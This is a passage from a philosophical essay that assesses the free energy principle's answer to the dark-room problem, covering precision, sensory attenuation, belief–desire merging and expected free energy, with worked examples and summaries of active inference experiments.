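In Thornton's thought experiment, four camera robots behaved differently because each assigned probabilities in its own way. Torresan and colleagues found a similar effect in an actual experiment. They trained four kinds of active inference agent, ten of each, to cross a grid of nine squares from one corner to the opposite one. All the agents used the same free-energy procedure and differed only in their preferences, which the researchers wrote by hand and which strongly affected the agents' behavior. Agents with a precise target square for every step all reached the goal in every episode from the eighth onwards. Agents with a preference only for the final destination learned more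 slowly, and their success rate fell sharply around episode 50 before it recovered. However, they discovered all six of the shortest routes, while the agents with step-by-step targets kept to the one they had been given.

Friston argues that natural selection gives animals their built-in expectations. He says the assumptions that distinguish one camera robot from another are prior beliefs, and therefore part of the model. Models compete, and the one with the lowest average free energy is selected. Thornton asks how there can be a single winner if surprise depends on the observer. Friston replies that surprise relative to a model is a property of that model, so one can compare models by it. In principle, one could rank the creatures in a wood by their average surprise.

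The table of robots shows a problem with this answer. The garden robot averages 2.01 bits of surprise in its garden, and the cave robot averages 0.01 bits in its dark room. If selection favored the lowest average surprise, it would favor cave robots wherever a dark room was available. The dark-room problem would then return, but for the selection of models instead of the choice of actions.

Friston could reply that a cave robot without a charger soon stops working, and that a creature succeeds only if it keeps its free energy low for a long time. That is reasonable, but it makes survival the test of success. To count the early shutdown as added surprise, one has to say how surprising an empty battery is, and the cave robot's own model might predict it perfectly. The reply works only if fitness and low free energy are the same thing. Friston mentions that some researchers think they are, but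 the dialogue gives no derivation.

Clark takes a more modest position. He accepts that creatures evolve under pressure to limit free energy, but thinks that a great many historical accidents also shape them, and that how much of the human mind the principle explains by itself is an open empirical question. Thornton replies that these accidents are the central issue, since the principle depends on them working and can't explain them. This seems right, because an explanation of why people leave dark rooms has to specify which expectations they have, and the principle alone does not supply those expectations.

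### Optimism and desire

Sun and Firestone make a related complaint with their comparison to Skinner's self-reinforcement. As an example of the kind of explanation they criticize, they quote a 2018 paper by Allen and Friston that attributes the search for company to a prior that "brains don't like to be alone".

Every finite reward can be converted into a matching set of expectations, so surprise minimization can reproduce any choice that reward maximization can. "We leave because we expect to leave" is therefore as empty as "we leave because leaving is rewarding". But supporters of reward theories don't usually claim to have done away with desire, as some supporters of surprise minimization do.

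Sun and Firestone dispute this claim in their second letter. To explain why people would leave the Homeostatic Room, a defender needs optimistic expectations that go beyond the body. Sun and Firestone object to the word "optimistic", because being optimistic means predicting that what one wants will happen. Most people would be optimistic in predicting a feast with friends, while an ascetic might be optimistic in predicting a day of solitary meditation, because they want different things. Defining optimism by what evolution favors doesn't help, since the ascetic isn't bound by evolved drives. In their view, the theory tacitly relies on the desires it was supposed to replace.

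A defender can drop the word "optimistic", because the number 0.01 makes the garden robot leave the dark whatever its engineer calls it. So the objection doesn't affect the mathematics, but it does count against the claim that predictions have replaced desires, because someone still has to choose the numbers, and they do what desires do. Van de Cruys and colleagues hope to go further than ordinary psychology by explaining how people learn their goals through Bayesian inference, but the agents that learned to seek out obstacles show that much of this work remains to be done.

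According to Junker and colleagues, predictive processing theorists must choose between simplicity and explanatory power. They can hold that the mind contains only predictions and leave some human behavior unexplained, or they can explain more by adding separate preferences. Adding preferences makes the theory look much like reinforcement learning or standard decision theory, which also keep probabilities and values separate.

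### Framework or hypothesis

Some defenders think the demand for a falsifiable claim is misplaced. In a 2018 interview that Sun and Firestone quote, Friston and his co-authors call it a category error to ask whether a framework is falsifiable. In the dialogue, Friston compares the free energy principle to the principle of least action in physics, which does not by itself describe the path of a planet or the course of a river. Scientists must work out the details for each case, and those details can be tested. In an example close to the dark room, Seth and colleagues say that agents can minimize several free-energy quantities with different properties, and that experiments could show which one best describes how agents behave when they leave.

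Sun and Firestone find the appeal to frameworks "a little too clever". They point out that reinforcement isn't a falsifiable hypothesis either, but the thesis that reinforcement accounts for everything people do can be false. The same is true of prediction. One can also ask which mental phenomena the framework helps to explain. Skinner at least had a reason for redescribing behavior in terms of reinforcement, since he thought talk of inner mental states was unscientific. Sun and Firestone ask what the corresponding reason is for redescribing it in terms of prediction. The tests that Seth and colleagues propose would not settle this, because if one free-energy quantity failed to match the behavior, researchers could try another and keep the general principle.

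*Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) still reports that the main criticism of the principle is its generality, and notes Friston's view that falsifiability is not a clear goal for a mathematical construct. In *The Physics of 'As If'*, Friston responds to Kirchhoff's 2025 book *The Idealized Mind*, which argues that one can treat the brain as performing inference only by idealizing it. He says the description can be exact at a suitable scale. For example, an astronomer can describe the moon's movement exactly by treating it as a sphere, although someone landing there needs to know about the craters. Friston argues that, at the scale of large groups of neurons, the brain behaves "as if" it were making inferences, and that this expresses a mathematical equivalence that allows several interpretations.

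That answers the complaint that the principle is literally false, but makes the complaint that it is trivial harder to answer. Nave, in *A Drive to Survive* (2025), argues that the principle can't explain the purposes of living things because it also applies to any stable inanimate system. A stone at the bottom of a well stays within a narrow range of states, and nobody thinks it avoids surprise on purpose. According to Nave, advocates who once hoped to explain biological purpose have responded by using the principle to eliminate the idea of it. Junker and colleagues point out that if the principle is only a way to redescribe a system, it doesn't limit the system's internal mechanism, which could include desires.

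In *Commentary on Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, Godfrey-Smith (2025) agrees with Seth that biology matters to the mind, but thinks that extending predictive processing beyond perception is probably a mistake. Leaving a dark room is an action, so explaining it through predictive processing requires that extension.

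## Acting on the world or revising the prediction

Even if a dark room violates an agent's expectations, the agent does not have to leave. The garden robot could remove its surprise by going outside or by no longer expecting the garden. Friston therefore needs to explain why the agent would move rather than revise its expectation.

### One state in place of two

Ordinary psychology explains why someone drinks water by citing a desire to quench their thirst and a belief that water will do it. Philosophers say that the two have different directions of fit, meaning that a person should change a belief that doesn't match the world but has a reason to change the world when it doesn't match a desire.

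Clark and others replace both states with prediction. In a passage that Sun and Firestone quote, Clark describes the desire to drink a glass of water now as a prediction that one is drinking it now. The prediction is false at first, and drinking removes the resulting errors. Dropping the prediction would also remove them, and may be much easier than finding water. Sun and Firestone ask why a thirsty agent that only minimizes prediction error should look for water instead.

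Someone who wants to drink still wants to after noticing that they aren't drinking. Anyone who treats the desire as a prediction has to explain why noticing this doesn't lead the person to revise the prediction. Van de Cruys and colleagues attribute this to the high precision of predictions, particularly those about the position of the body.

### How a prediction moves an arm

Suppose a woman reaches for a glass. In active inference, her brain predicts the sensations of posture and movement (proprioception) that her muscles and joints would produce if her arm were already moving. The prediction travels down to the spinal cord, where it conflicts with signals from an arm that is still at rest. Reflex arcs, which link sensory nerves to motor neurons, then contract the muscles until the felt position matches the predicted one. The cortex therefore doesn't have to work out commands for the muscles,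 as it does in the more traditional theory of optimal motor control.

However, signals from the resting arm also reach the brain as evidence that the arm isn't moving. If the brain trusts this evidence, it will drop the prediction and the reflexes will have nothing to fulfil. *The Many Roles of Precision in Action* (Limanowski, Adams and colleagues, 2024) describes the proposed solution, called sensory attenuation, in which the brain briefly lowers the precision of the incoming signals so that the prediction survives long enough for the reflexes to make it true. According to *A Duet for one*, the brain must also raise the precision of the errors that drive the muscles, or the reflexes will be too weak.

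A simple example shows the effect of precision. An agent's hand rests on a table at position 0, and the agent expects it to be at a glass 10 centimeters away. Let o be the felt position and v the position the agent believes the hand to be in. With fixed precisions, the Gaussian error formula becomes

F = ½ [ Πₒ (o − v)² + Πₚ (v − 10)² ]

and the belief with the lowest free energy is

v = (Πₒ o + 10 Πₚ) / (Πₒ + Πₚ)

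Suppose the agent starts by believing that its hand is at the glass and then updates this belief continuously. A reflex moves the hand towards the believed position at a rate of three times the remaining distance per second. The expectation lasts one second.

| | Agent that trusts its senses | Agent that trusts its prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Sensory precision Πₒ | 99 | 1 |
| Precision of the expectation Πₚ | 1 | 99 |
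| Free energy at the start | 4,950 | 50 |
| Belief after the first update | 0.1 cm | 9.9 cm |
| Free energy after the first update | 49.5 | 49.5 |
| Position of the hand after one second | 0.3 cm | 9.5 cm |

The agent that trusts its senses removes 99% of its free energy by revising its belief, and its hand barely moves. For the agent that trusts its prediction, revising the belief removes almost none. It still believes that its hand is near the glass, so the reflex has a distant target and moves the hand most of the way there.

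The reflex has a fixed strength in this example. If its strength were instead sensory precision times sensory error, the initial pull on the hand would be 99 × 0.1 = 9.9 for one agent and 1 × 9.9 = 9.9 for the other, and they would move identically. Lowering sensory precision therefore helps only if the reflex has a separate weight, so the point in *A Duet for one* about the errors that drive the muscles is essential.

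The result also depends on the expectation lasting only a second. If it lasted indefinitely, the agent that trusts its senses would reach 9.5 centimeters too, after about a hundred seconds. In this example, precision determines how quickly the agent acts on its expectation but doesn't explain why the expectation persists.

### Evidence for sensory attenuation

Brown, Adams and colleagues (2013), in *Active inference, sensory attenuation and illusions*, simulated an agent that can press on something or feel something press on it. It senses its own force through both proprioception and touch, but an outside force only through touch. The researchers gave it an expectation that its own force would briefly rise to 1. The agent gave its senses less precision the more force it believed it was producing, and a single parameter set how strong this effect was. With the parameter at 6, the agent produced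 the force it expected. At 2, sensory evidence outweighed the expectation, and the researchers report that the agent failed to move. But when they varied the parameter more widely, the agent produced about half the maximum force at 2. The two descriptions don't fit together well, although in both cases movement weakens as the senses gain influence.

Measurements in people support part of the account. Limanowski and colleagues review experiments in which researchers stimulate a nerve in the arm and record the response of the cortex. The response is smaller while people move, and even while they prepare to move. In people with Parkinson's disease who have trouble starting or sustaining movements, this reduction is weak or absent without dopamine medication and returns with it. But the response also shrinks when something else moves the person's limb, which doesn't require the person to maintain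 a prediction of movement. Optimal motor control also includes sensory attenuation, for a different reason, but Brown and colleagues object that this theory can't explain why people become less sensitive to outside stimuli that arrive up to 400 milliseconds before they start to move. These findings make it likely that attenuation accompanies movement, but they are weaker evidence that people could not move without it.

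A more elaborate simulation by Limanowski and colleagues also complicates the claim. They simulated an arm that points at targets and has a planning level above its reflexes. Raising sensory precision left the arm's movements fairly normal but greatly exaggerated its reflexes. Lowering the precision of its choice between plans nearly stopped it, leaving it somewhere between the targets. The effect of sensory precision on movement evidently depends on how the rest of the model uses that precision. Vance's *Action Prevents Error* rejects the reflex account and proposes that an agent acts to prevent prediction errors instead of creating an error and then removing it.

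### Whether the agent needs an accurate model

The agent that reaches for the glass starts with the false belief that its hand is at 9.9 centimeters, when the hand is still on the table. A note in *What do predictive coders want?* turns this into an objection, which Klein credits to Wolfgang Schwartz. Many predictive theories hold that people perceive whatever their brains currently predict. Taken literally, this would mean that people act because they hallucinate having already reached their goal. Klein considers this absurd and suggests that an organism could predict its actions instead, which would let it represent both the problem and its progress accurately. According to Junker and colleagues, Clark answers that the predictions are counterfactual, meaning that they concern what the person would sense if they acted.

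Baltieri and Buckley are less concerned about inaccuracy. In 2019 they built a simulated agent using active inference to examine what the dark-room problem means for such an agent. They concluded that the paradox is mainly due to a long-standing belief that agents should encode accurate models of the world, a belief they consider typical of traditional computational theories of cognition.

The hand example gives their diagnosis some support, since the agent with the inaccurate belief reaches the glass while the one with the nearly accurate belief leaves its hand on the table. But an inaccurate model doesn't generally lead an agent out of the dark. A robot that stubbornly and wrongly expected darkness would leave the garden to look for it. An accurate model doesn't have to trap an agent either, as Junker and colleagues show with their example of an agent that prefers red in a blue world. The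 trouble comes from the narrower assumption that one set of predictions must both describe the world and supply the agent's goals. Baltieri and Buckley's proposal keeps the single set and relaxes the demand for accuracy, but someone still has to specify which inaccuracies the agent should have.

### Klein's case against unrevisable predictions

A theorist could guarantee that an agent acts by supposing that evidence can't change some of its predictions. Sun and Firestone observe that "I won't die of thirst" is too vague to guide anyone, but "I drink water when I'm thirsty" might work. An agent that can't revise this second prediction has to drink when it's thirsty to make the prediction true.

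Klein objects that people do give up the prediction that they will drink when thirsty. Someone who learns that the local water is unsafe will stay thirsty, as will someone on a religious fast or a hunger strike that excludes drink. If predictions drive all behavior, each of these people must have revised a prediction about what they do when thirsty. The original prediction could include these exceptions, but if evidence can't change it, they must have been there from the start, and nobody is born knowing about fasting rituals. Sun and Firestone add that a prediction with enough exceptions describes what a person does but no longer explains it.

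Klein takes the argument further in *A Humean challenge to predictive coding* (2021), which draws on the philosopher David Lewis. Junker and colleagues quote Lewis's view that "any values can go with any credences", where credences are degrees of belief. In their summary of Klein's challenge, the predictions behind an action must resist revision, or the agent will revise them instead of acting. But the agent must also be able to revise them when it learns that the action is no longer worthwhile.

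A special rule could allow revision only when the water is contaminated, but an agent using ordinary Bayesian updating would also treat a long thirst as evidence that it doesn't drink when thirsty. Giving the prediction high precision only delays this revision. Suppose the agent that trusts its prediction keeps checking its motionless hand and treats each check, with a precision of 1, as independent evidence about where the hand should be. After 99 checks, the evidence weighs as much as the original expectation, and the agent's expectation has fallen from 10 centimeters to 5. An agent whose desires are separate from its beliefs avoids the problem. When it learns about the contamination, it can start to prefer bottled drinks to tap water without changing its other beliefs.

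Van de Cruys and colleagues argue that the predictions can be revised. They say that goals differ in how much evidence it takes to change them, and that the same expectation can work as a goal at one time and as a belief at another. They imagine a child who aims to be brilliant at math, discovers that she isn't and lowers her expectation. The hunger striker's ideological expectation outweighs the bodily ones because it has higher precision. They add that the generative model includes expectations about when to act and when to update.

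This answers the strict version of Klein's objection. To reach for the glass, the agent needed a prediction that outweighed its senses for a second, not one that it could never revise. Van de Cruys and colleagues also cite placebo research in which experimenters changed how much pain relief people got by changing their confidence that relief would come. This is evidence that confidence in a prediction can affect the body, although pain relief is not an action.

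It is harder to explain what sets the precision. Van de Cruys and colleagues say that precision depends crucially on the agent's confidence that it can bring about the expected state. This fits the child, who stops aiming for something she can't achieve, but it doesn't fit thirst. A sailor adrift without fresh water becomes more certain every hour that no drink is coming, yet his desire for one keeps growing. A defender can answer that expectations about the body have high precision from birth. But then the sailor's confidence doesn't explain how strong the expectation is, and the theory needs another explanation of why knowing that water is contaminated can override it.

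Junker and colleagues also warn that if a person adjusts precision at will to suit their needs, the explanation introduces a second agent inside the first, with its own motives. To avoid this, the explanation must derive precision from prior expectations and evidence by Bayesian rules. But then a theorist must show why, under those rules, news about the water weakens the prediction while days of thirst do not. Saying that the model includes expectations about when to act and when to update leaves this part of Klein's objection unanswered, because the origin of those expectations also needs explaining.

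Junker and colleagues also ask how precision could decide between two equally precise predictions, as when a donkey stands between two identical bales of hay. They reject the suggestion that random noise in the brain would settle the choice, because the options would then no longer be equal. This objection seems weaker than the others, since the donkey needs only to start moving, and noise would be enough for that.

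### Inadequate or intractable

In *What do predictive coders want?*, Klein argues that solutions to the dark-room problem are either empirically inadequate or computationally intractable. His target is predictive coding, the version of predictive processing in which the brain passes prediction errors from level to level. The drinking example shows how both problems can arise. A few fixed predictions will be wrong about people who fast. An agent with a separate prediction for every circumstance would need too many, since 20 yes-or-no conditions already have more than a million combinations. Junker and colleagues make a similar point about choosing between actions. An agent that assigns each action a value can compare them on one scale, while an agent without values needs long chains of predictions about what it will do under which conditions.

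A defender could reply that the agent doesn't have to store all these predictions, just as a chess program works out moves from general rules instead of storing one for every position. But the program also has a way to score positions, which is the kind of separate value the theory was meant to avoid. Even if expectations supply the score, the agent still has to compute the right prediction in time.

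Klein doubts that a brain could do this quickly if its levels exchanged only prediction errors. Suppose someone opens their front door and finds an elephant. If the error signal carries a single bit of information, the brain learns only that its guess was wrong and must keep guessing. If the signal carries the full difference between the guess and the elephant, it is as large as a complete description of the elephant, so sending only the error saves nothing. Intermediate signals save some capacity but require more rounds of guessing, which an animal facing a lion has no time for. Klein accepts that the trade-off can be worthwhile in particular cases, such as some forms of motor control. Van de Cruys and colleagues describe how precision could resolve conflicts between predictions, but they don't estimate how much computation this would take, so they leave the charge of intractability unanswered.

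### Predictions people hope to prove wrong

In their second letter, Sun and Firestone raise a problem that would remain even if someone explained how precision works. People often predict things they don't want to happen. Someone going out for the evening may expect from experience to drink too much, and so bring less cash and ask friends to keep an eye on them. In ordinary psychology, this person expects to drink too much but doesn't want to. If predictions drive action, the expectation should make them drink more. Their friends, who have been warned and now expect the same thing, should encourage them to drink. An investor who expects a stock-market crash should try to cause one, and a voter who expects a favorite candidate to lose should campaign for the opponent.

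The reply by Van de Cruys and colleagues predates this objection, but their mechanism gives defenders a partial answer. Only precise predictions about the body trigger movement. A forecast about the stock market or the election doesn't specify a position for anyone's arm, so reflexes cannot fulfil it.

The drinker is a harder case because the forecast is about the drinker's own actions, including lifting one glass after another. A defender could say that the brain gives these movements low precision while they are only part of a forecast, much as people can imagine raising an arm without doing so. But the drinker may be almost certain how the evening will go, and may leave money at home as a result. The forecast would then need high precision to guide the precautions and low precision to keep it from causing the drinking. Precision would no longer measure a single kind of confidence, and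 the theory would need another way to distinguish predictions the agent should fulfil from those it should try to prevent.

Sun and Firestone consider two other replies. The first is that people don't know their own predictions, and the drinker really predicts a sober evening, but this would require an implausible degree of self-ignorance. The second is that the real prediction is "I will drink too much or I will prevent it", but then a theorist has to explain why the agent fulfils one half and not the other. Neither reply accounts for someone who expects the worst and does nothing.

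An agent whose preferences are separate from its beliefs can handle the drinker's case. It can forecast a drunken evening, prefer a sober one and choose a plan that makes the forecast less likely to come true. The objection therefore remains unanswered only for theories that merge belief and desire.

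## Expected free energy and the value of information

An agent that keeps its preferences separate from its beliefs must still choose between plans without knowing how they will turn out. Seth and colleagues base their reply to the dark-room problem on this kind of choice. They concede that leaving a dark room can temporarily raise prediction error, but argue that what an agent does now affects what it observes later, and that an agent that knows its surroundings can avoid more errors in the long run. It should therefore accept some surprise now in order to learn.

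Suppose an agent is in a dark room. Food is outside, equally likely to be on the left or the right, and an arrow on a sign by the door points to it. Under the agent's prior preferences, which work as its goals, darkness has a surprise of 3 bits, an arrow 3 bits whichever way it points, food 1 bit and a place without food 7 bits. The agent has two moves, and if it goes left or right it has to stay there. Staying in the dark for both moves gives a total surprise of 6 bits. Guessing a side averages 4 bits a move, or 8 in total. Looking at the sign and then following the arrow gives 3 + 1 = 4 bits, the lowest total of the three, so the agent chooses to look first.

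Looking would still be the best plan if an arrow had a surprise of 4 bits. The first move would then be more surprising than staying put, but the total would be 5 bits instead of 6. This is the reply in its simplest form, and it doesn't require any liking for information as such. (SMiRL agents can also accept surprise early in an episode, and their reward has no term for information either.)

However, the agent's plan has to make its second move depend on what it sees. If it could only compare fixed sequences, "look, then go left" would total 3 + 4 = 7 bits, and the agent would stay in the dark. Such an agent needs another reason to look, which expected free energy provides by rewarding information directly.

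### Preference cost and information gain

The expected free energy of a plan is

G = average preference cost − expected information gain

The preference cost of an observation o is −log₂ C(o), where C(o) is the agent's prior preference for it. The information gain is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's beliefs about the hidden state after and before the observation. The agent averages both over the observations it predicts under a plan and favors plans with a low G. *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (2022) adds a further gain for what the agent would learn about the parameters of its own model, such as how reliable signs are in general.

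For the first move alone in the example, staying in the dark has a penalty of 3 bits and gives the agent no information, so it scores 3. Looking at the sign has the same penalty, but the arrow turns a fifty-fifty belief into certainty, a gain of 1 bit. Looking has the lower score, 2, so the agent looks even if it has no plan for what to do next.

The same score has a second form. What an observation reveals about the hidden state s is the entropy of the observation minus the entropy it would still have if the agent already knew the state:

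information gain = H(o) − H(o | s)

Putting this into the definition gives

G = [average preference cost − H(o)] + H(o | s)

The part in brackets is the divergence of the predicted observations from the preferred ones. Active inference researchers call it risk, and it made the garden robot turn away from the picture of the hedge. The last term is ambiguity, which measures how unpredictable the observations would still be to an agent that knew the true state. The table applies both forms to the example and adds a broken sign whose arrow spins at random. All figures are in bits.

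| First move | Preference cost | Information gain | Risk | Ambiguity | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the dark | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Look at the working sign | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Look at the broken sign | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The two signs are equally hard to predict, but only the working one has any advantage over the dark room. An agent with an accurate model would therefore not watch a noisy television for information, whereas a curious agent rewarded for raw prediction error would.

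A modest preference for darkness is enough to keep the agent indoors. The information is worth 1 bit, which is offset by a factor of two in preferred probability. Each arrow has a preference of 1/8. If darkness had a preference of 0.3 instead of 1/8, staying would score about 1.7 and the agent would stay. After one look the agent knows where the food is, so a second look scores 3, the same as staying, and even the slightest extra preference for darkness would then keep it inside. In the example, the agent first goes out to get information from the sign, then goes out again because it has a built-in preference for food.

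Even the 1-bit advantage depends on how the engineer defines the preferences. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, note that defining preferences over hidden states instead of observations may change what the agent does, although the two forms are mathematically equivalent. Suppose the engineer assigns a preference of 1/8 to being at the sign, instead of 1/8 to each arrow, and no preference about where the food is. Each arrow then has a preference of 1/16 and a surprise of 4 bits. Subtracting the 1 bit of information leaves 3 bits, so the agent has no reason to look.

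### A maze with a cue

The standard test of this score is a T-shaped maze that Friston and others used in 2015. One of the two arms contains a reward, and a cue elsewhere in the maze reveals which. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026) used a version with five locations in which the agent can only move between neighboring ones, so visiting the cue requires a detour. The agent planned four moves ahead and had a preference only about its final location. Each method ran for 200 episodes.

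They also built a harder maze, in which a setting controls how reliably the agent's moves work. At the highest setting they always work. At lower settings a move may put the agent in a safe spot it can never leave. Ending there earns 0.33, while the right goal earns 1 and the wrong one −1, provided the setting is at its highest. A cue reveals the right goal, but visiting it uses up a move, incurs a small penalty and leaves the agent at a random location. The safe spot resembles a dark room, since it offers a modest payoff and nothing further to do.

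| Method | Visits cue in T-maze | Finds reward in T-maze | Visits cue in harder maze | Reaches right goal in harder maze | Ends in safe spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free energy with information terms | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Free energy with preferences only | 0% | 48% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| The same, corrected for wishful planning | 0% | 52% | 0% | 17% | 64% |
| Expected free energy of fixed plans | 100% | 100% | 66% | 61% | 21% |
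| Expected free energy, foreseeing later beliefs | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% | 6% |

The correction in the third row stops the agent from planning as if chance events will turn out in its favor. No agent without the information terms ever visited a cue. In the T-maze, these agents picked an arm blindly and were right about half the time. In the harder maze, the agent with only preferences went to the safe spot in every episode.

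Nuijten and colleagues' conclusion that information terms are necessary for reliable information-seeking seems too strong. The agents that ignored the cue could adapt their moves to their location, but they could not plan to go left after one cue and right after the other. An agent able to do that would visit the cue in the T-maze for the reward alone, just as the agent in the dark room looked at the sign to save 2 bits. The fourth row of the table also supports this. That agent had the information terms, but it skipped the cue in a third of the episodes because it compared only fixed sequences of moves. Anticipating its own later choices would have helped it more than the information terms did.

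In a third environment, the agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal while seeing only a three-by-three patch around itself. The information terms made no difference to its success rate, which was 89% over 100 episodes both with them and with only the correction for wishful planning. The agent came across the key and the door as it moved around, so it didn't need the information terms to make it look for them.

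### A test with eye movements

People also look for information before they act. In *Human visual exploration reduces uncertainty about the sensed world*, Mirza, Adams and colleagues (2018) tested whether expected free energy describes this search. They recorded the eye movements of 22 people, most of them students, who each did five blocks of 100 trials. Every trial showed a grid of four squares, and each square's content appeared only when the person looked at it. One square always held a bird. The right answer was "flee" if a cat was next to the bird, "feed" if a seed was next to it, and "wait" if a seed was diagonally across from it.

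A correct answer earned two points and a wrong one lost four. Participants also lost points for uncovering squares, starting with a quarter of a point for the first, half a point for the second, and so on. Uncovering all four took away 2.5 points, more than a correct answer earned, so it was better to choose squares well and stop early. Participants also had a time limit of two to four seconds.

The researchers fitted two models to each person's eye movements. One predicted the next look from expected free energy, which includes information gain, and the other from preferences alone. They compared the models by log evidence, the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the data, which penalizes needless complexity. The model with information gain had higher log evidence for every participant. The total difference was about 888, or about 40 per person, which is very large by the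 usual standards for such comparisons.

Many people also looked at the squares in a habitual order, most often left to right, as in reading, or clockwise, and Mirza and colleagues had to add such habits to their model to account for the data. People who relied less on a habit tended to classify the scenes more accurately. With only four squares, though, a habitual path and an informative one sometimes coincide, and participants had time to look everywhere. The researchers expect a larger grid to make the two easier to tell apart.

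The comparison doesn't show why people want the information. Both models considered only the next eye movement. With that limit, a model that counts only points assigns little value to uncovering a square, because doing so loses points immediately and the reward comes later. A model that planned the whole trial might look at the same squares just to answer correctly. The data are strong evidence that people look where they will reduce their uncertainty, but a person who cared only about the score would do that too.

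### Does curiosity follow from minimizing surprise?

Seth and colleagues claim more than that learning can be worthwhile. They say the terms that reward exploration "arise naturally out of the mathematical formalism" when an agent minimizes free energy over a sequence of future steps. *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, which they cite for the mathematics, reaches a rather different conclusion, although its three authors also wrote the reply with Seth.

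Its argument starts from how theorists usually justify expected free energy. Agents minimize free energy, so an agent must expect to choose plans that will minimize it in future, or it would not be that kind of agent. The argument needs a definition of the free energy of a future that hasn't happened yet, and Millidge and colleagues show that there is more than one candidate. The most direct one keeps the formula for variational free energy and averages it over predicted observations. They call it the free energy of the future:

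free energy of the future = E[ log q(s | o) − log p̃(o, s) ]

expected free energy = E[ log q(s) − log p̃(o, s) ]

E is the average over the observations and states that the agent predicts under a plan, and p̃ is its generative model with the preferences built in. The formulas differ in one place. The first uses the agent's belief after the observation, q(s | o), as ordinary variational free energy does, and the second uses its belief beforehand, q(s). The difference between them is exactly the expected information gain:

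expected free energy = free energy of the future − information gain

On this derivation, expected free energy rewards exploration because its definition subtracts an exploration term. Extending free energy into the future does not require that subtraction.

The change also costs the theory the upper bound on surprise that made free energy useful in the first place. The free energy of the future is still never smaller than expected surprise under the agent's preferences, but expected free energy usually is. Once the agent's inferences are accurate, it lies below expected surprise by the amount of the information gain, and an agent can lower it by widening that gap. In the example, an arrow has a surprise of 3 bits and looking at it scores 2, but the arrow is no less surprising for that. (If the agent's inferences are poor enough, the error in them can exceed the information gain, and expected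 free energy is then an upper bound after all.)

Millidge and colleagues also say that the free energy of the future discourages exploration, because it equals an accuracy term plus information gain and the agent minimizes the sum. This effect is easy to overstate, because with exact inference better accuracy offsets the penalty for information, leaving only the preference cost. The accuracy term and information gain are 2 bits and 1 bit for the working sign, and 3 bits and 0 bits for the dark room, so both options total 3 bits. If the agent considers only its first move, it therefore has no reason to look at the sign or to avoid it. If it adds up the preference cost of both moves and plans to follow the arrow, it looks.

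Millidge and colleagues scored each time step separately, and they suspect that a principled account of exploration would have to connect the steps and include learning. Their suggestion is close to the informal reply that Seth and colleagues gave first. It supports the idea that a surprise minimizer may leave a dark room to learn something useful, but not the general drive to seek information that the formula for expected free energy describes.

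The replacement that Millidge and colleagues propose is the divergence between the future the agent predicts and the one it prefers. It also rewards information gain, and it reduces to ordinary free energy when the agent has an actual observation, so the same quantity can serve for perceiving and planning. But when inference is accurate, the new score equals the risk without the ambiguity. The broken sign then scores 2, as good as the working one, and the agent has as much reason to watch a randomly spinning arrow as to find out where the food is. They describe the extra term as a further push to explore.

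Friston had earlier claimed a bound in the other direction. In *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019), expected free energy is an upper bound on the surprise of a future "autonomous" state, meaning a state of the system's interior or of the parts through which it acts. The two claims do not directly contradict each other, because Millidge and colleagues are concerned with the surprise of observations, and the 2019 result belongs to a theory about physical systems that settle into a steady state. Millidge and colleagues object that this theory derives expected free energy from a Gibbs free energy, which leaves unexplained why an agent should minimize the Gibbs free energy.

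An older disagreement concerns how to interpret the information terms. Ortega and Braun (2015), in *What is epistemic value in free energy models of learning and acting?*, accept that these terms can act as exploration bonuses under certain conditions, but also interpret them as measuring the effort of processing information. In that interpretation, an agent changes its beliefs or strategy only when the benefit justifies the effort. An information term may therefore describe an agent that seeks information or one that limits how much it processes, depending on the term's sign.

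### Derivations from 2025 and 2026

Recent work tries to recover expected free energy from ordinary variational free energy by changing the agent's model and leaving the objective alone. The result first appeared as a theorem in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2025), and Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries published a revised version with the maze experiments in 2026. They start with a generative model of the future and multiply it by the agent's preferences. Then they multiply it by three further factors, which they call epistemic priors:

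- The first gives more weight to plans that keep many future states open.
- The second favors states that produce predictable observations.
- The third favors observations that would change the agent's beliefs about unknown parameters, such as which arm holds the reward. An observation worth 1 bit of information gets twice the weight of one that is worth nothing.

Minimizing variational free energy under this enlarged model is the same as minimizing expected free energy plus a complexity term, which penalizes the agent for departing from its original model's predictions. The proof works because each factor supplies a term that would otherwise be missing.

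This lets a single procedure handle both perception and planning, and Nuijten and colleagues could use it in the key-and-door environment, which was too large for the standard active inference software. The procedure also produces a response to each possible situation instead of a fixed sequence of moves. But as an explanation of where curiosity comes from, it moves the assumption from the objective into the model. Nuijten and colleagues acknowledge that they constructed the epistemic priors to make the formula come out as expected free energy, not to express any intuitive prior preference.

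The factors are also unusual priors because they depend on the agent's current beliefs. What counts as informative changes as the agent learns, so its model of what will happen has to change too, and the computer must search for beliefs that are consistent with the priors they generate. This search converged reliably in the experiments. Still, these priors are very different from a fixed expectation that evolution could have given an animal, such as the expectation of a certain body temperature.

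Two other papers take the same approach. According to *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025), planning emerges from priors under which an agent's paths minimize expected free energy. The paper describes expected free energy as information gain with costs or constraints added. This reverses the usual emphasis, since the agent's goal is to learn and its preferences limit how it does so. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) extends the epistemic priors to agents that are still learning how their world works. This requires one such prior for each part of the model that the preferences don't already cover, and a separate correction to cancel the credit that variational free energy would otherwise give for acting at random.

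None of this refutes *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* An engineer can make a robot curious by making it expect to learn, just as a low expectation of darkness made the garden robot leave the dark. A defender can reply that animals evolved this kind of curiosity because those that explore find more food, but evolution could equally have given them a plain desire to find things out.

### How far ahead the agent looks

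The simpler claim that an agent may accept surprise now to avoid more later needs a time horizon, but none of these derivations. Sun and Firestone ask over what period minds minimize expected free energy: "A day? A lifetime? The arc of our species?" Seth and colleagues speak only of long horizons and extended sequences, terms that Sun and Firestone think could accommodate almost any result.

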